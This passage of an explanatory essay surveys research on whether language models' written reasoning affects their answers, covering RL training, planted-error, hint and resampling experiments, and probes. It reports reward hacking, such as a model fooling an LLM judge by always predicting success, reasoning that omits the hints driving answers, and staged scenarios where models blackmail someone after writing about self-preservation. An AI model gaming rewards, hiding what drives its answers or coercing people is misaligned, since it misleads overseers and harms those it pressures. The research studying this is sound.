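The random pick is also unrealistic, since a network can usually do better than chance without writing anything. Let h be the probability that it picks the safe door without its forecast. The expected reward becomes qp + (1 − q)h, and the push towards following the forecast becomes p − h. In a familiar position, h may be 0.95. The push towards following a forecast that is right 90% of the time is then −0.05, so the reward favours ignoring the forecast, because the model does better without it. In an unfamiliar position, where h is near 0.5, the push is about 0.4, so the reward favours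 following the same forecast.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for following a written prediction when the prediction beats whatever the network would do otherwise, so it is risky to say in general that it does or doesn't teach a model to use foresight. A model that can win most games of four-in-a-row by looking at the immediate result of each move may get little reward for using what it writes about later moves. One way to estimate q for a real model is to plant an error in its reasoning and measure how often the error carries through to the answer.

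### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero's text changed

To track how R1-Zero's reasoning changed during training, DeepSeek asked three experts for words that signal reflection and merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". By the end of training, the model wrote these words five to seven times as often as at the start. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

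Accuracy rose too, especially on difficult problems. On the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, it went from about 55% to 90%. If checking caught real errors, the formula would predict both increases, because texts with checks would receive more reward than average and become more common.

But DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an attempt, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, at about step 8,200, almost the same time as the jump in "wait". It attributes a jump in both performance and response length to that change. A model with more room can go over its work more often, and attempts that used to run out of space can finish and earn a reward. Longer responses also contain more of most words, so part of the rise in the overall count may reflect length. DeepSeek presents the spike as a sign that the model learns particular forms of reflection at particular stages.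 That may be right, but this one run can't separate that effect from the effect of the longer limit.

The list also measures self-checking rather than planning. None of the ten words marks a prediction of an action's consequences, and "but" and "however" appear in almost any long text. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the model often signals a change of mind with "alternatively" as well as "wait". "Alternatively" is probably the closest thing to a marker for a second candidate action, but it isn't on DeepSeek's list. So the rise in reflective words shows that R1-Zero came to write more about mistakes, but gives little evidence of whether the model weighed the consequences of its options more.

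### Was the reflection already in the base model?

DeepSeek describes R1-Zero's behaviour as emerging during reinforcement learning, but acknowledges that the base model had seen many reasoning traces in pretraining. The base model learned from web pages and e-books, and DeepSeek found that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says the exposure to reasoning traces lets the model produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning can pick out the good ones.

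*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested the base model on 500 MATH problems with R1-Zero's template. The model wrote "Aha", "wait" and promises to verify the problem even before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did so more often, but its self-reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. This is compatible with DeepSeek's finding that "wait" was nearly absent early in training, if the base model rarely wrote the word and training made it more frequent. Attempts to reproduce the training on other models gave similar evidence. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites one in which self-reflection appeared at epoch 0, before training had made any real difference, and another in which the model corrected itself in complex ways without adopting the human tone of DeepSeek's "aha moment".

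Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. A base model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. A model that scores low on single attempts may therefore be able to solve problems that it rarely gets right.

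The trained models solved more problems than the base models on a single attempt, but fewer when both had many attempts. This held for the Qwen2.5 and Llama models that Yue and colleagues tried and for every mathematics benchmark they used. With 128 attempts on the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. They conclude that the training makes good reasoning more likely but adds no fundamentally new kind of reasoning, and may even narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

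With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they took the questions that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of its 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found long, reflective reasoning in the base model's answers to the hardest questions on the 2024 AIME exam. They selected those examples by hand from 2,048 attempts, so the examples show that the base model can reason this way but not that it often does.

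Their result fits the factor π(z | x) in the formula, because the reward can only strengthen reasoning that the model sometimes writes. Training may still take a model beyond its base, because it changes the weights. After some steps the model may regularly write things that used to be very rare, and those can lead to others. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation from a stronger model can add new patterns of reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning with a suitable curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base.

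*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the origin of the wording. It traces the word "wait" through the training histories of open models to find where it came from. It also cites several earlier studies, including one by Gandhi and colleagues (2025), that found reflective behaviour in base models before any reinforcement learning.

Eighteen of the models Kou and colleagues examined had gone through reinforcement learning directly from a base model that did not use "wait". Their accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of them still used the word fewer than 0.05 times per thousand tokens. One of these, Open-Reasoner-Zero, went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in almost 2.4 million tokens. Its base model scored so low partly because of the prompt template. No other phrase for opening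 a reflection, such as "hmm" or "hold on", replaced "wait". The exception was a model based on Qwen3-4B, and the researchers suspect that its base had already learned the word without using it much.

Training data was a far more reliable source of the word "wait". Of 14 models that started without the word and then trained on examples of reasoning traces, 13 began using it. In OLMo-3, whose developers released the model at every stage of training, "wait" rose from 0.04 occurrences per thousand tokens after pretraining to 4.03 after a middle stage that included reasoning traces.

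Reinforcement learning can make a model that already uses the word "wait" use it more or less often, depending on the training recipe. In the developers' own training run for OLMo-3, "wait" rose from 4.9 occurrences per thousand tokens to a peak of 17.0, then settled at about 12. Kou and colleagues ran their own recipe for 400 steps from the same base model, and the rate fell slightly. They also used 512 correct solutions to teach a small mathematics model to open sentences with "Wait", then trained it with their recipe. The word disappeared, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. This could have been partly because long answers were hitting the length limit and earning no reward, so they repeated the experiment with a much higher limit. The word almost disappeared again.

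For a word that has little effect on the answer, the formula predicts about this much variety, because the reward doesn't consistently favor or discourage it. But the word did have some function in OLMo-3. Kou and colleagues gave the model the start of a correct solution, either unchanged or with one arithmetic error added, and checked whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. Reinforcement learning raised the rate from 47.1% to 73.7% for texts with an error, and from 19.9% to 25.4% for texts without one. The trained model writes "wait" more often when nothing is wrong, but its "wait" is also a better sign of an error.

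Of the results in this dispute, this one most favors the view that the text matters. A model that only imitated how people express doubt would write "wait" as often after correct steps as after faulty ones. But a model can notice an error without fixing it, and the test did not measure whether the answers improved. It also covered only arithmetic errors and models with at most 32 billion weights.

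Both sides of the argument over origins sometimes overstate what it settles. Reinforcement learning mostly works with language the model already had, and accuracy can improve greatly without the words people associate with reflection. Neither finding shows whether the predictions in a trained model's text affect its choices, and none of these studies counted predictions.

### Rewarding the text itself

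Developers can also reward the reasoning directly. When DeepSeek trained the full R1, it added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted this drop for the sake of readability. It based its harmlessness reward on both the reasoning and the final answer, but its helpfulness reward on the final answer alone, to interfere less with the reasoning.

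In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) directly rewarded accurate predictions, which rewards for language or harmlessness do not do. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with 3 billion weights that reads images and text, on five tasks: pushing boxes onto targets (Sokoban), crossing a grid without falling into holes (FrozenLake), finding an object in a simulated home, moving objects with a simulated robot arm, and writing code that reproduces a picture.

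Wang and colleagues trained separate copies of a model that received an image at each turn and output one or more actions. Before acting, some copies wrote nothing, some wrote freely, and others had to describe the current state, predict the next one, or do both. Until the final version, the reward covered only task success and correct format, so a copy that had to write a prediction received no extra reward for getting it right.

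| Training | Average over five tasks | Sokoban | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| No thinking | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Free thinking | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Description only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Prediction only | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Description and prediction | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Full method | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

On average, thinking beats not thinking and structured prediction beats free thinking, but the evidence for written foresight is more mixed on individual tasks. In Sokoban, which takes more planning than most of the other tasks, the copy of the model that wrote nothing did exactly as well as the one that thought freely, and the copy that wrote predictions without descriptions did worse than both. Most of the advantage of thinking comes from three tasks on which the copy without it scored 0.09, 0.00 and 0.00. One of these was the search for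 an object in a home, where the untrained model scored 0.24. Training that leaves a model worse than it started has probably gone wrong, so the score of 0.28 for the copy without thinking may understate what a model can do without written reasoning.

The full method made two changes at once. First, it added a reward at every turn for accurate text:

r_reason = 0.5 × (match between the described and the actual state) + 0.5 × (match between the predicted and the actual next state)

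Another language model, GPT-4.1 nano, judged the match, either directly or by extracting facts from the text for a program to compare. Second, Wang and colleagues changed how the training assigns credit. They first estimated how good each turn was and then spread that credit over the turn's tokens, instead of feeding one result back from the end of the episode. The picture task has no next state to predict, so it received only the second change.

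The average rose from 0.76 to 0.82, and Sokoban improved most, from 0.61 to 0.79. In a version of the model with 7 billion weights, the same two changes raised Sokoban from 0.63 to 0.92, though a different model with 2 billion gained only three points. Separate training runs suggest that both changes contributed. The reward for accuracy gave consistent but limited gains, while the new way of assigning credit brought larger gains on some tasks and made training unstable on others.

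In the two-door example, a reward for accuracy adds a term βp to the expected reward. The push towards accuracy becomes q + β, which is positive even if the model never follows its forecasts. This could help the model that got stuck with forecasts that were right a third of the time. Its forecasts would improve even while it ignored them, and once they were right more than half the time, the reward would favour following them. But the push towards following stays at p − 0.5, so the extra reward doesn't directly train the model to follow its forecasts.

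The format makes that connection look doubtful. The model first writes its reasoning, usually including the action it plans to take, then its prediction, and then the action. In one example in the prompt, the model writes that it needs to go down and push the box, then predicts where the box will end up. It predicts the result of only one plan, so it has no alternative to compare. The prediction could still lead the model to change its action at the last moment, but it is poorly placed to guide the choice.

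Learning to predict where a box will go may help a network represent boxes and walls more accurately in its hidden states. It could then choose better moves whether or not it uses the prediction it wrote, which may explain the gains. Wang and colleagues can't rule this out because they compared copies with different training. Changing the written predictions of one trained copy and watching its moves could show whether it uses them.

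Their appendix shows that responses were varied and descriptive early in training, but later became short and followed templates, with little changing except the direction or the object. This happened with and without the reward for accuracy, and Wang and colleagues consider it a common pattern in reinforcement learning. They suggest it may be efficient when the task only calls for a few discrete actions, which is reasonable, as a good planner may not need many words. But some of the templates don't fit the situation. In one late Sokoban sample, the model writes that the player will move right and push the box right to the target, but the target is directly above the box. Another sample has the same mistake with left instead of right.

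In FrozenLake, the model learned to satisfy the judge by writing "The player will be at the position of the gift", the gift being the goal, for very different positions. The judge's instructions made this easier by telling it to accept any prediction once the player had reached the goal. The Sokoban instructions had a similar rule for a box on its target. A model that often succeeds can therefore earn much of the reward by always predicting success. Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking. They saw more of it with their new way of assigning credit, which makes the model better at finding whatever earns reward, including the judge's weaknesses.

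When training rewards how reasoning looks, the model can learn to write sentences that the judge approves without learning to predict or to act on its predictions.

Language-model judges have also been wrong when researchers used them only to measure reasoning. Kou and colleagues had human experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 according to whether they revised an earlier step. The experts found that revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning. One judge found a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second roughly agreed with the experts. Wang's judge had an easier task because it could compare each prediction with the true state of the game. But it was still a small model following imperfect instructions, and the model in training could find gaps in those instructions over thousands of attempts.

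DeepSeek saw a related problem with its helpfulness reward, which came from a neural network trained on pairs of answers compared by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. As training went on, the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell. DeepSeek had used fixed rules to reward reasoning tasks because it expected models to exploit neural reward networks.

Wang and colleagues also moved towards rules. In their revised method, a language model turns the written prediction into a list of facts, and a program compares the list with the truth. The score, called F1, is high only if the prediction gets most of the facts right and leaves few out. The program also tracks the model's most frequent sentences. In Sokoban, if a response matches one of these and scores below 0.7, the model loses 0.1 of its reward. These rules make it much harder to earn reward with an empty prediction,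 but a model could still write an accurate one after settling on its move.

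## Does changing the written reasoning change the answer?

Reinforcement learning doesn't ensure that a model follows its written reasoning closely. Researchers have tested this by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes, mostly on school arithmetic, exam questions and logic puzzles, because a program can mark the answers. These tasks seldom involve choosing an action, but the experiments measure how much an answer depends on the text before it. They have also revealed several ways such tests can mislead.

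### Cutting, corrupting, replacing, resampling

The simplest intervention is to cut the reasoning short. For example, the experimenter stops the model after the third of eight steps and makes it answer. If the answer is the same as after all eight, the last five steps did not change it. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) repeats the test after every step and counts all steps after the last useful one as unfaithful. That seems too strict for steps that check earlier ones. A model may reach the answer 1,692 in step three and spend the other five steps verifying it. Cutting those five steps doesn't change the answer, but they would have mattered if step three had been wrong.

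An experimenter can also plant an error, as in the multiplication of 47 by 36, and see whether it reaches the answer.

Replacing the reasoning with filler, such as the string of dots mentioned earlier, tests whether its content matters or only the extra computation.

Resampling is the least intrusive way to change the written reasoning, because the model might have written each replacement anyway. The experimenter deletes a sentence, has the model write another in its place and continue to the end, and repeats this many times.

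Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for this work in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut short the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models, added mistakes to it, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler. The models relied heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Where reasoning improved the answers, the gains did not seem to come from the extra computation or the exact phrasing, which suggests that they came from the content. On most tasks, larger and more capable models relied less on their written reasoning.

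Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turn such interventions into scores. Let p be the probability that a model gives its answer after its own reasoning, and p′ the probability of the same answer after the intervention. When they remove the reasoning, or replace it with equally long reasoning about a different problem, the score is

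(log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′)

A score near 1 means that the answer depends on the text, and a score near 0 means that it doesn't. If p is 0.9 and p′ is 0.1, the score is 0.91. However, a small fall in probability can score higher than a large one. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 scores 0.83, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.10 scores 0.54. The score is therefore hard to interpret without the original probabilities.

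### Hints that the text leaves out

A hint experiment changes the question but does not edit the model's reasoning. In the version described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the experimenter records the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then asks it again, preceded by a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is an option the model did not choose the first time. If the model switches to C, the experimenter checks whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

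In early work of this kind, Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that models can take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then write reasoning that rationalises it, according to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024). Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models trained with reinforcement learning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When those models relied on hints, they mentioned them less than 20% of the time, as Jia and Mu (2026) report in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*.

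Other tests give very different rates. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Cornish and Rogers gave R1 445 logic puzzles, and according to *Lie to Me* (2026), it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Part of this gap may arise because the model has reason to discuss a hint that conflicts with its own working, but may have little to acknowledge when a hint agrees with an answer it was already reaching.

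When a hint changes the answer but the written reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer, and anyone who reads it to find out why the model chose C will be misled. The hint may still have shaped the reasoning, which then produced the answer, as the order of a list did in the earlier job applicant example. An experimenter could test this by keeping the reasoning, deleting the hint from the question and asking for the answer again. If the model still answers C, the hint worked at least partly through the reasoning.

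A model may also change its answer by chance. Suppose a weak hint seems to move 8 answers out of 100, but in 4 of those cases the model would have switched to the same option if the experimenter had asked again without the hint. In those 4 cases the hint had no effect, and a model that left it out reported accurately. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* warns that searching for the hint's words can also mislead in the opposite way, since a text may repeat a hint that had no influence on it.

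### One wrong step

Jia and Mu's study is the most detailed test of planted errors so far. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps and changed one step, either a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. They then deleted the later steps, which still contained the correct result, and made the model continue from the changed step.

In an example adapted from theirs, Mia has 5 apples, buys 3 more and gives half of them away. The model's first step is "she buys 3 more, so she has 5 + 3 = 8". The experimenter changes this to "she buys 7 more, so she has 5 + 7 = 12" and removes the steps after it.

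- The model may ignore the change and write that half of 8 is 4. The number 8 no longer appears anywhere, so the network must have worked out 5 + 3 again from the question.
- It may correct the change by writing that the problem says 3 and not 7, that the total is therefore 8, and that half of 8 is 4.
- It may follow the change and write that half of 12 is 6.

A model gets the answer wrong only if it follows the error, so a program can usually spot that case. When the answer is right, it takes judgement to tell whether the model corrected the error or ignored it. Jia and Mu used another language model, Claude Haiku, as the judge, and the share of right answers it classed as "ignored" went from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on how its instructions were worded. Two people who relabelled 500 cases mostly changed "corrected" to "ignored". The rate at which models follow errors is much more reliable.

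For Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters (weights), the wrong step carried through to the answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives these rates for all three models, with each model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
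| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answer starts to depend on its written reasoning as the task becomes harder for the model. The two-door example suggests something similar, because following a written forecast helps only when the network would do worse without it. A network can recompute 5 + 3 in a single step, so a wrong written total does little harm. It is less likely to manage a long calculation that way, so a wrong intermediate result has more influence.

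However, the comparison across the three datasets is confounded because Jia and Mu changed numbers or operators in GSM8K and changed text in the other two. The text edits asserted a wrong answer, ruled out the right one, reversed a conclusion, added a false analogy or denied a fact. To separate the effects of edit type and task difficulty, they ran the missing combinations on Gemma, using multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard as the hard task.

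| Edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Jia and Mu compare 6.5% with 64.5%, but those two figures differ in both the edit and the task. Between the same two tasks, the rate rises from 3.9% to 64.5% with numerical edits, but only from 6.5% to 18.6% with text edits. The size of the numerical error hardly mattered, as adding just 1 to a number in the arithmetic task led to a wrong answer 68.1% of the time. On two other computational tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which involve true-or-false expressions and counting objects, numerical edits carried through in only 18.9% and 16.2% of cases. An edit seems to change the answer only when it alters something the model is calculating with.

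In a regression on all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained deviance and the kind of edit for 0.8%. These are shares of what the regression explains, not of all the variation. Difficulty, measured by accuracy, also can't fully explain how often a model follows an error. Llama answered 55.3% of GSM8K correctly and Gemma 57.9% of BIG-Bench Hard, so the tasks were about equally hard for them, but Llama followed 12.4% of the errors and Gemma 40.9%.

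The cleanest comparison is within MMLU, where the format and the edits stay the same. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology, where its accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it was 36%. The BIG-Bench Hard figure is less reliable. Human readers checked a random sample of 60 continuations from all three datasets and judged that the error carried through in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. Most of the difference came from answers that a program had marked wrongly. The rates from human readers still rose with difficulty, from 0% on GSM8K to 15% on MMLU and 24% on BIG-Bench Hard.

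A harmless rewording at the same point would be a useful control, since almost any change might lead a model to the wrong answer if it had barely reached the right one. Jia and Mu partly address this worry by counting how often words and numbers found only in the altered step reappear in the continuation. These words and numbers reappeared slightly more often in the continuations that went wrong.

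The reasoning-trained model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, followed far fewer errors. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of self-checking that reinforcement learning instilled. But it is a Qwen model trained on R1's written traces, so it would have acquired any such habit by imitation. They also edited only the numbered steps that the model wrote after its thinking had ended, so the experiment didn't alter the written deliberation itself. If the thinking was still in view, the model could have found the right value there. The model's accuracy on GSM8K was 38.5%, compared with about 85% in public tests, and filtering left only 1,603 continuations.

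The three models Jia and Mu tested all have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Since larger models can do more without writing out their reasoning, their text may start to matter only on much harder problems.

Two of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks resemble written foresight, because the model has to say what state an action leads to. In one, the model tracks who has what as people swap objects. Jia and Mu changed a step so that, for example, Alice had the wrong ball after a swap. Gemma followed such errors in 18.5% of cases. In the other task, which involves following directions, it followed them in 45.1%. So a false statement about the result of an action sometimes changes a small model's answer. But in these tasks the question dictates the actions, so the model doesn't choose among them.

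### The last line

A planted error can also mislead because of its position. Many GSM8K solutions end with a line like "The answer is 24". Garcia (2026) shows in *The Last Word Often Wins* that this line can determine the result of an experiment on reasoning.

Garcia gave small open models a finished solution and asked for the answer. When he corrupted the last third of the solution, the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters fell from 97% to 21%. Corrupting the first or the middle third had no effect. He then removed only the answer line and repeated the test. Corrupting the last third now lowered accuracy by just 4 points, from 96% to 92%. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer, so the first result does not show that the important reasoning happens near the end.

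He also kept all the correct steps and changed only the answer line to a wrong number. The 3-billion-parameter model gave the wrong number 63% of the time. Qwen and Mistral models with about 7 billion parameters gave it 100% and 98% of the time, respectively. The rate was 30% for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and 1% for a Qwen model with 32 billion. Size doesn't explain all of this trend, because some of the smaller models saw a more forcefully worded conclusion. With the plain wording, the rate still fell steeply, from 59% to 6% to 1% for the Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

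The position of the wrong answer also mattered. When Garcia moved it to a header above the question, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed it only 2% of the time. The same model followed the wrong line 90% of the time before instruction tuning, so the tuning is not the main cause.

In a different experiment, Garcia stopped the 3-billion-parameter model after each step of its solution and asked for the answer. The model was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after the whole solution. The answer wasn't available at the start, so the steps contributed to it. However, an interrupted model may fail to state an answer that its hidden states already encode, a possibility the next section discusses.

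Text can therefore affect the answer in two ways. While the model is writing, each step can help it reach the next one. When it reads a finished text, it may take the answer from the last line and make little use of the steps. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, which appears in both studies, followed 5.1% of the errors when Jia and Mu changed a GSM8K step and made it continue, but 98% of the wrong answer lines that Garcia put at the end of a finished solution. Neither figure alone measures how much the model uses its reasoning.

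The noughts-and-crosses trace from the start ends with "So I'll play 2". If an experimenter changes this to "So I'll play 3", a small model will probably play 3, which shows only that its move follows the stated conclusion. If the experimenter instead rewrites the prediction that X can finish at 4 or 8 and leaves the last line alone, the model will probably play 2. The prediction may still have led the model to that conclusion, which remains in the trace after the edit. The informative test is to rewrite the prediction, delete everything after it and let the model continue.

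Jia and Mu's design does this, but some of their text edits restore the answer line in another form. A model that follows an edit such as "The answer is clearly B" in the middle of its reasoning may only be deferring to a stated answer. On MMLU, Gemma followed 31.0% of the edits that asserted a wrong answer and 8.5% of those that denied a fact. On GSM8K, Llama wrote nothing further in 97.7% of cases when the altered step declared a wrong number to be the answer. Denying a fact is closer to changing a prediction, so the 8.5% rate is the better guide to how Gemma treats its written premises.

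Most of Garcia's tests use arithmetic solutions with an explicit last line, and most of the solutions came from the dataset, not the model. To check whether the source mattered, he had the 3-billion-parameter model write its own solutions. It followed a wrong last line in those 69% of the time, about as often as with the dataset's solutions.

### Sentences the model would write itself

Researchers write most planted errors by hand or with a program, and the result is often a sentence that the model would never produce, so the probability π(z | x) of the edited text is close to zero. Jia and Mu acknowledge this about their assertion that the answer is clearly the Golgi apparatus. Training has shaped what the model does after texts it actually writes, so when it reacts to an edited text, it may be reacting to how unusual the text is. Jia and Mu reply that models increasingly have to continue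 from text they did not write, such as a faulty search result or another program's output. That is a good reason to run the test, but the test doesn't address whether a model uses its own predictions.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid the problem by resampling. They take a sentence S from a reasoning trace, have the model write on 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it, and compare the final answers. A replacement sentence often means the same as the original, which would hide the effect, so they keep only the runs whose new sentence differs clearly in meaning. The importance of S is then

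D = Σ_a P(a) log(P(a) / Q(a))

In this formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Q(a) is the probability of answer a when the trace contains S, and P(a) is the probability when it contains a different sentence instead. Suppose the model answers 19 in 90% of runs with S and 20 in the rest, but with the different sentence it answers 19 in 40% and 20 in 60%. Then D = 0.4 log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. If S made no difference, D would be 0.

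The main tests used a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They covered 10 competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace analysed for each. Sentences that state a plan, express doubt or backtrack had the most influence on the answer. Sentences that carry out calculations had less, although they were the most common kind.

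Bogdan and colleagues got a different ranking with an older method, which stops the model after each sentence and forces an answer. Calculations then came out as the most important. One problem shows why both results make sense. The model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, and it was heading for the wrong answer, 20. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal, which made the correct answer, 19, much more likely. A forced answer at that point was still wrong because the model hadn't done the conversion yet. The calculations were necessary, but once the model had decided to do them, it was almost certain to carry them out.

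Deleting a calculation may have little effect, because the model writes it again. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) raise this difficulty in *Thought Branches*, and it applies to predictions too. If a model writes "X has to play 7" in nearly every run, deleting that sentence once does not remove the prediction.

Planning sentences differ from predictions. "I'll solve this by applying the area formula", an example from Bogdan and colleagues, describes what the model will do, but not what would happen otherwise or how two outcomes compare. *Thought Anchors* therefore provides good evidence that a few early sentences can direct everything after them, but weaker evidence about statements of consequences. The sample is also small, at 20 traces from 10 problems.

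Macar and colleagues come closer to the question by studying models that decide what to do. In staged scenarios that give a model the opportunity to blackmail someone, it sometimes writes about preserving itself before it acts. A reader would naturally take such sentences for the motive, but they found that the sentences had little causal effect and do not seem to drive the blackmail. They also compared resampling with hand-made edits in decision tasks, and found that the edits had small and unstable effects. A researcher who used only the edits could wrongly conclude that the reasoning hardly matters.

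Resampling can test only sentences for which the model sometimes writes an alternative. If a model always predicts X's reply correctly, no run will contain a false prediction, and the experimenter has to write one. Resampling also takes a lot of compute. The average trace in *Thought Anchors* had 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so generating 100 continuations from every sentence would take roughly 30 million tokens for one trace.

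A model that corrects an edit has still read it, whichever method the experimenter uses, as with the false line in noughts and crosses. Even a model that returns to 8 without mentioning the edit may rely on the written reasoning when it is consistent with the question and recompute only when it isn't.

A model may rely on its written reasoning even when corrupting part of it barely changes the answer, as Garcia's largest model shows. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 30% of the problems correctly from the question alone and 100% when given all the steps but no answer line. Corrupting any third of the steps lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, presumably because the model could reconstruct what was missing from the question and the remaining steps. An experimenter can get around this by changing information that appears nowhere else, such as a result the model has looked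 up, because the model then has nothing to check it against.

### Training on the wrong reasoning

Some researchers change the reasoning during training instead of afterwards, as in the maze experiments that Kambhampati and colleagues describe. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports the same pattern. Models trained on reasoning swapped between problems did about as well as models trained on the correct reasoning, and often better, especially on problems unlike those in the training data. The models trained on swapped reasoning wrote invalid reasoning throughout.

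As with the maze results, we can learn little from this result about networks trained on sound reasoning. If the reasoning in the training examples is unrelated to the answer, the network can learn to predict the answer only from the question, so nothing in training would lead it to use what it writes.

Liu and colleagues use almost the same method for a different purpose. They trained one copy of OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion parameters, on questions about alternating binary strings paired with reasoning about calendar dates, and on questions about dates paired with reasoning about the sizes of islands. They call the intended result "internalized reasoning" and treat it as a fault, which they created to check that their scores could detect it. They chose tasks on which a small model was right less than 20% of the time without reasoning and more than 90% of the time with it, so the reasoning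 text would normally be useful.

Their scores also suggest a test for this fault in a model that nobody has tampered with. If the model has the fault, its answers should get worse when it can't write anything, but stay the same when it writes the same amount about something else. For a model that plans moves in a game, the equivalent would be moves that get worse without written deliberation but are as good after several paragraphs analyzing a different game as after its usual deliberation.

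## Has the model settled on its answer before it writes?

The small model that Garcia interrupted may have had an answer in its hidden states that it didn't write, and editing the text can't show whether the answer was there. Researchers therefore look for the answer in the hidden states at points where the model has written little or nothing. They can then change the hidden states and see whether the answer changes.

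### Reading an answer and pushing it

A probe is a small classifier that reads information from hidden states. Suppose a set of questions all have yes or no answers. A researcher runs the model on a few hundred of them, records the hidden state h at the last token before the reasoning starts, and notes which answer the model eventually gives. Let μ_yes be the average hidden state for questions that end in yes, and μ_no the average for the rest. Then

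w = μ_yes − μ_no

is the direction in which the two groups differ. If hidden states had only two numbers, averages of (3, 1) and (1, 1) would give w = (2, 0), and only the first number would help to predict the answer. For a new question, the probe measures how closely h points along w, and a high score predicts yes.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUC, the probability that a random question the model ends up answering yes scores higher than a random one it ends up answering no. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

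A high AUC doesn't show that the model has already chosen its answer. In the noughts-and-crosses example, the hidden state presumably encodes that X holds two opposite corners. If the model always plays a side square in such positions, a probe could predict the move from that fact alone, even if the model only works out its move later. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a simpler example, a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far ahead, though the task needs no planning.

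Steering tests whether the direction has any effect. The researcher adds it to the hidden state while the model runs:

h′ = h + αw

Here α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes towards no. If the answers change, the direction influences them. A large push in any direction can garble a model's output, so the researcher also has to test random directions of the same length for comparison.

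### Small models with an answer ready

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) applied both methods to five instruction-tuned models with up to 9 billion parameters. These weren't reasoning models, but the prompt contained worked examples and told them to think step by step. The models had to spot anachronisms, check simple logical deductions, and judge whether an action is socially acceptable and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The probe read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

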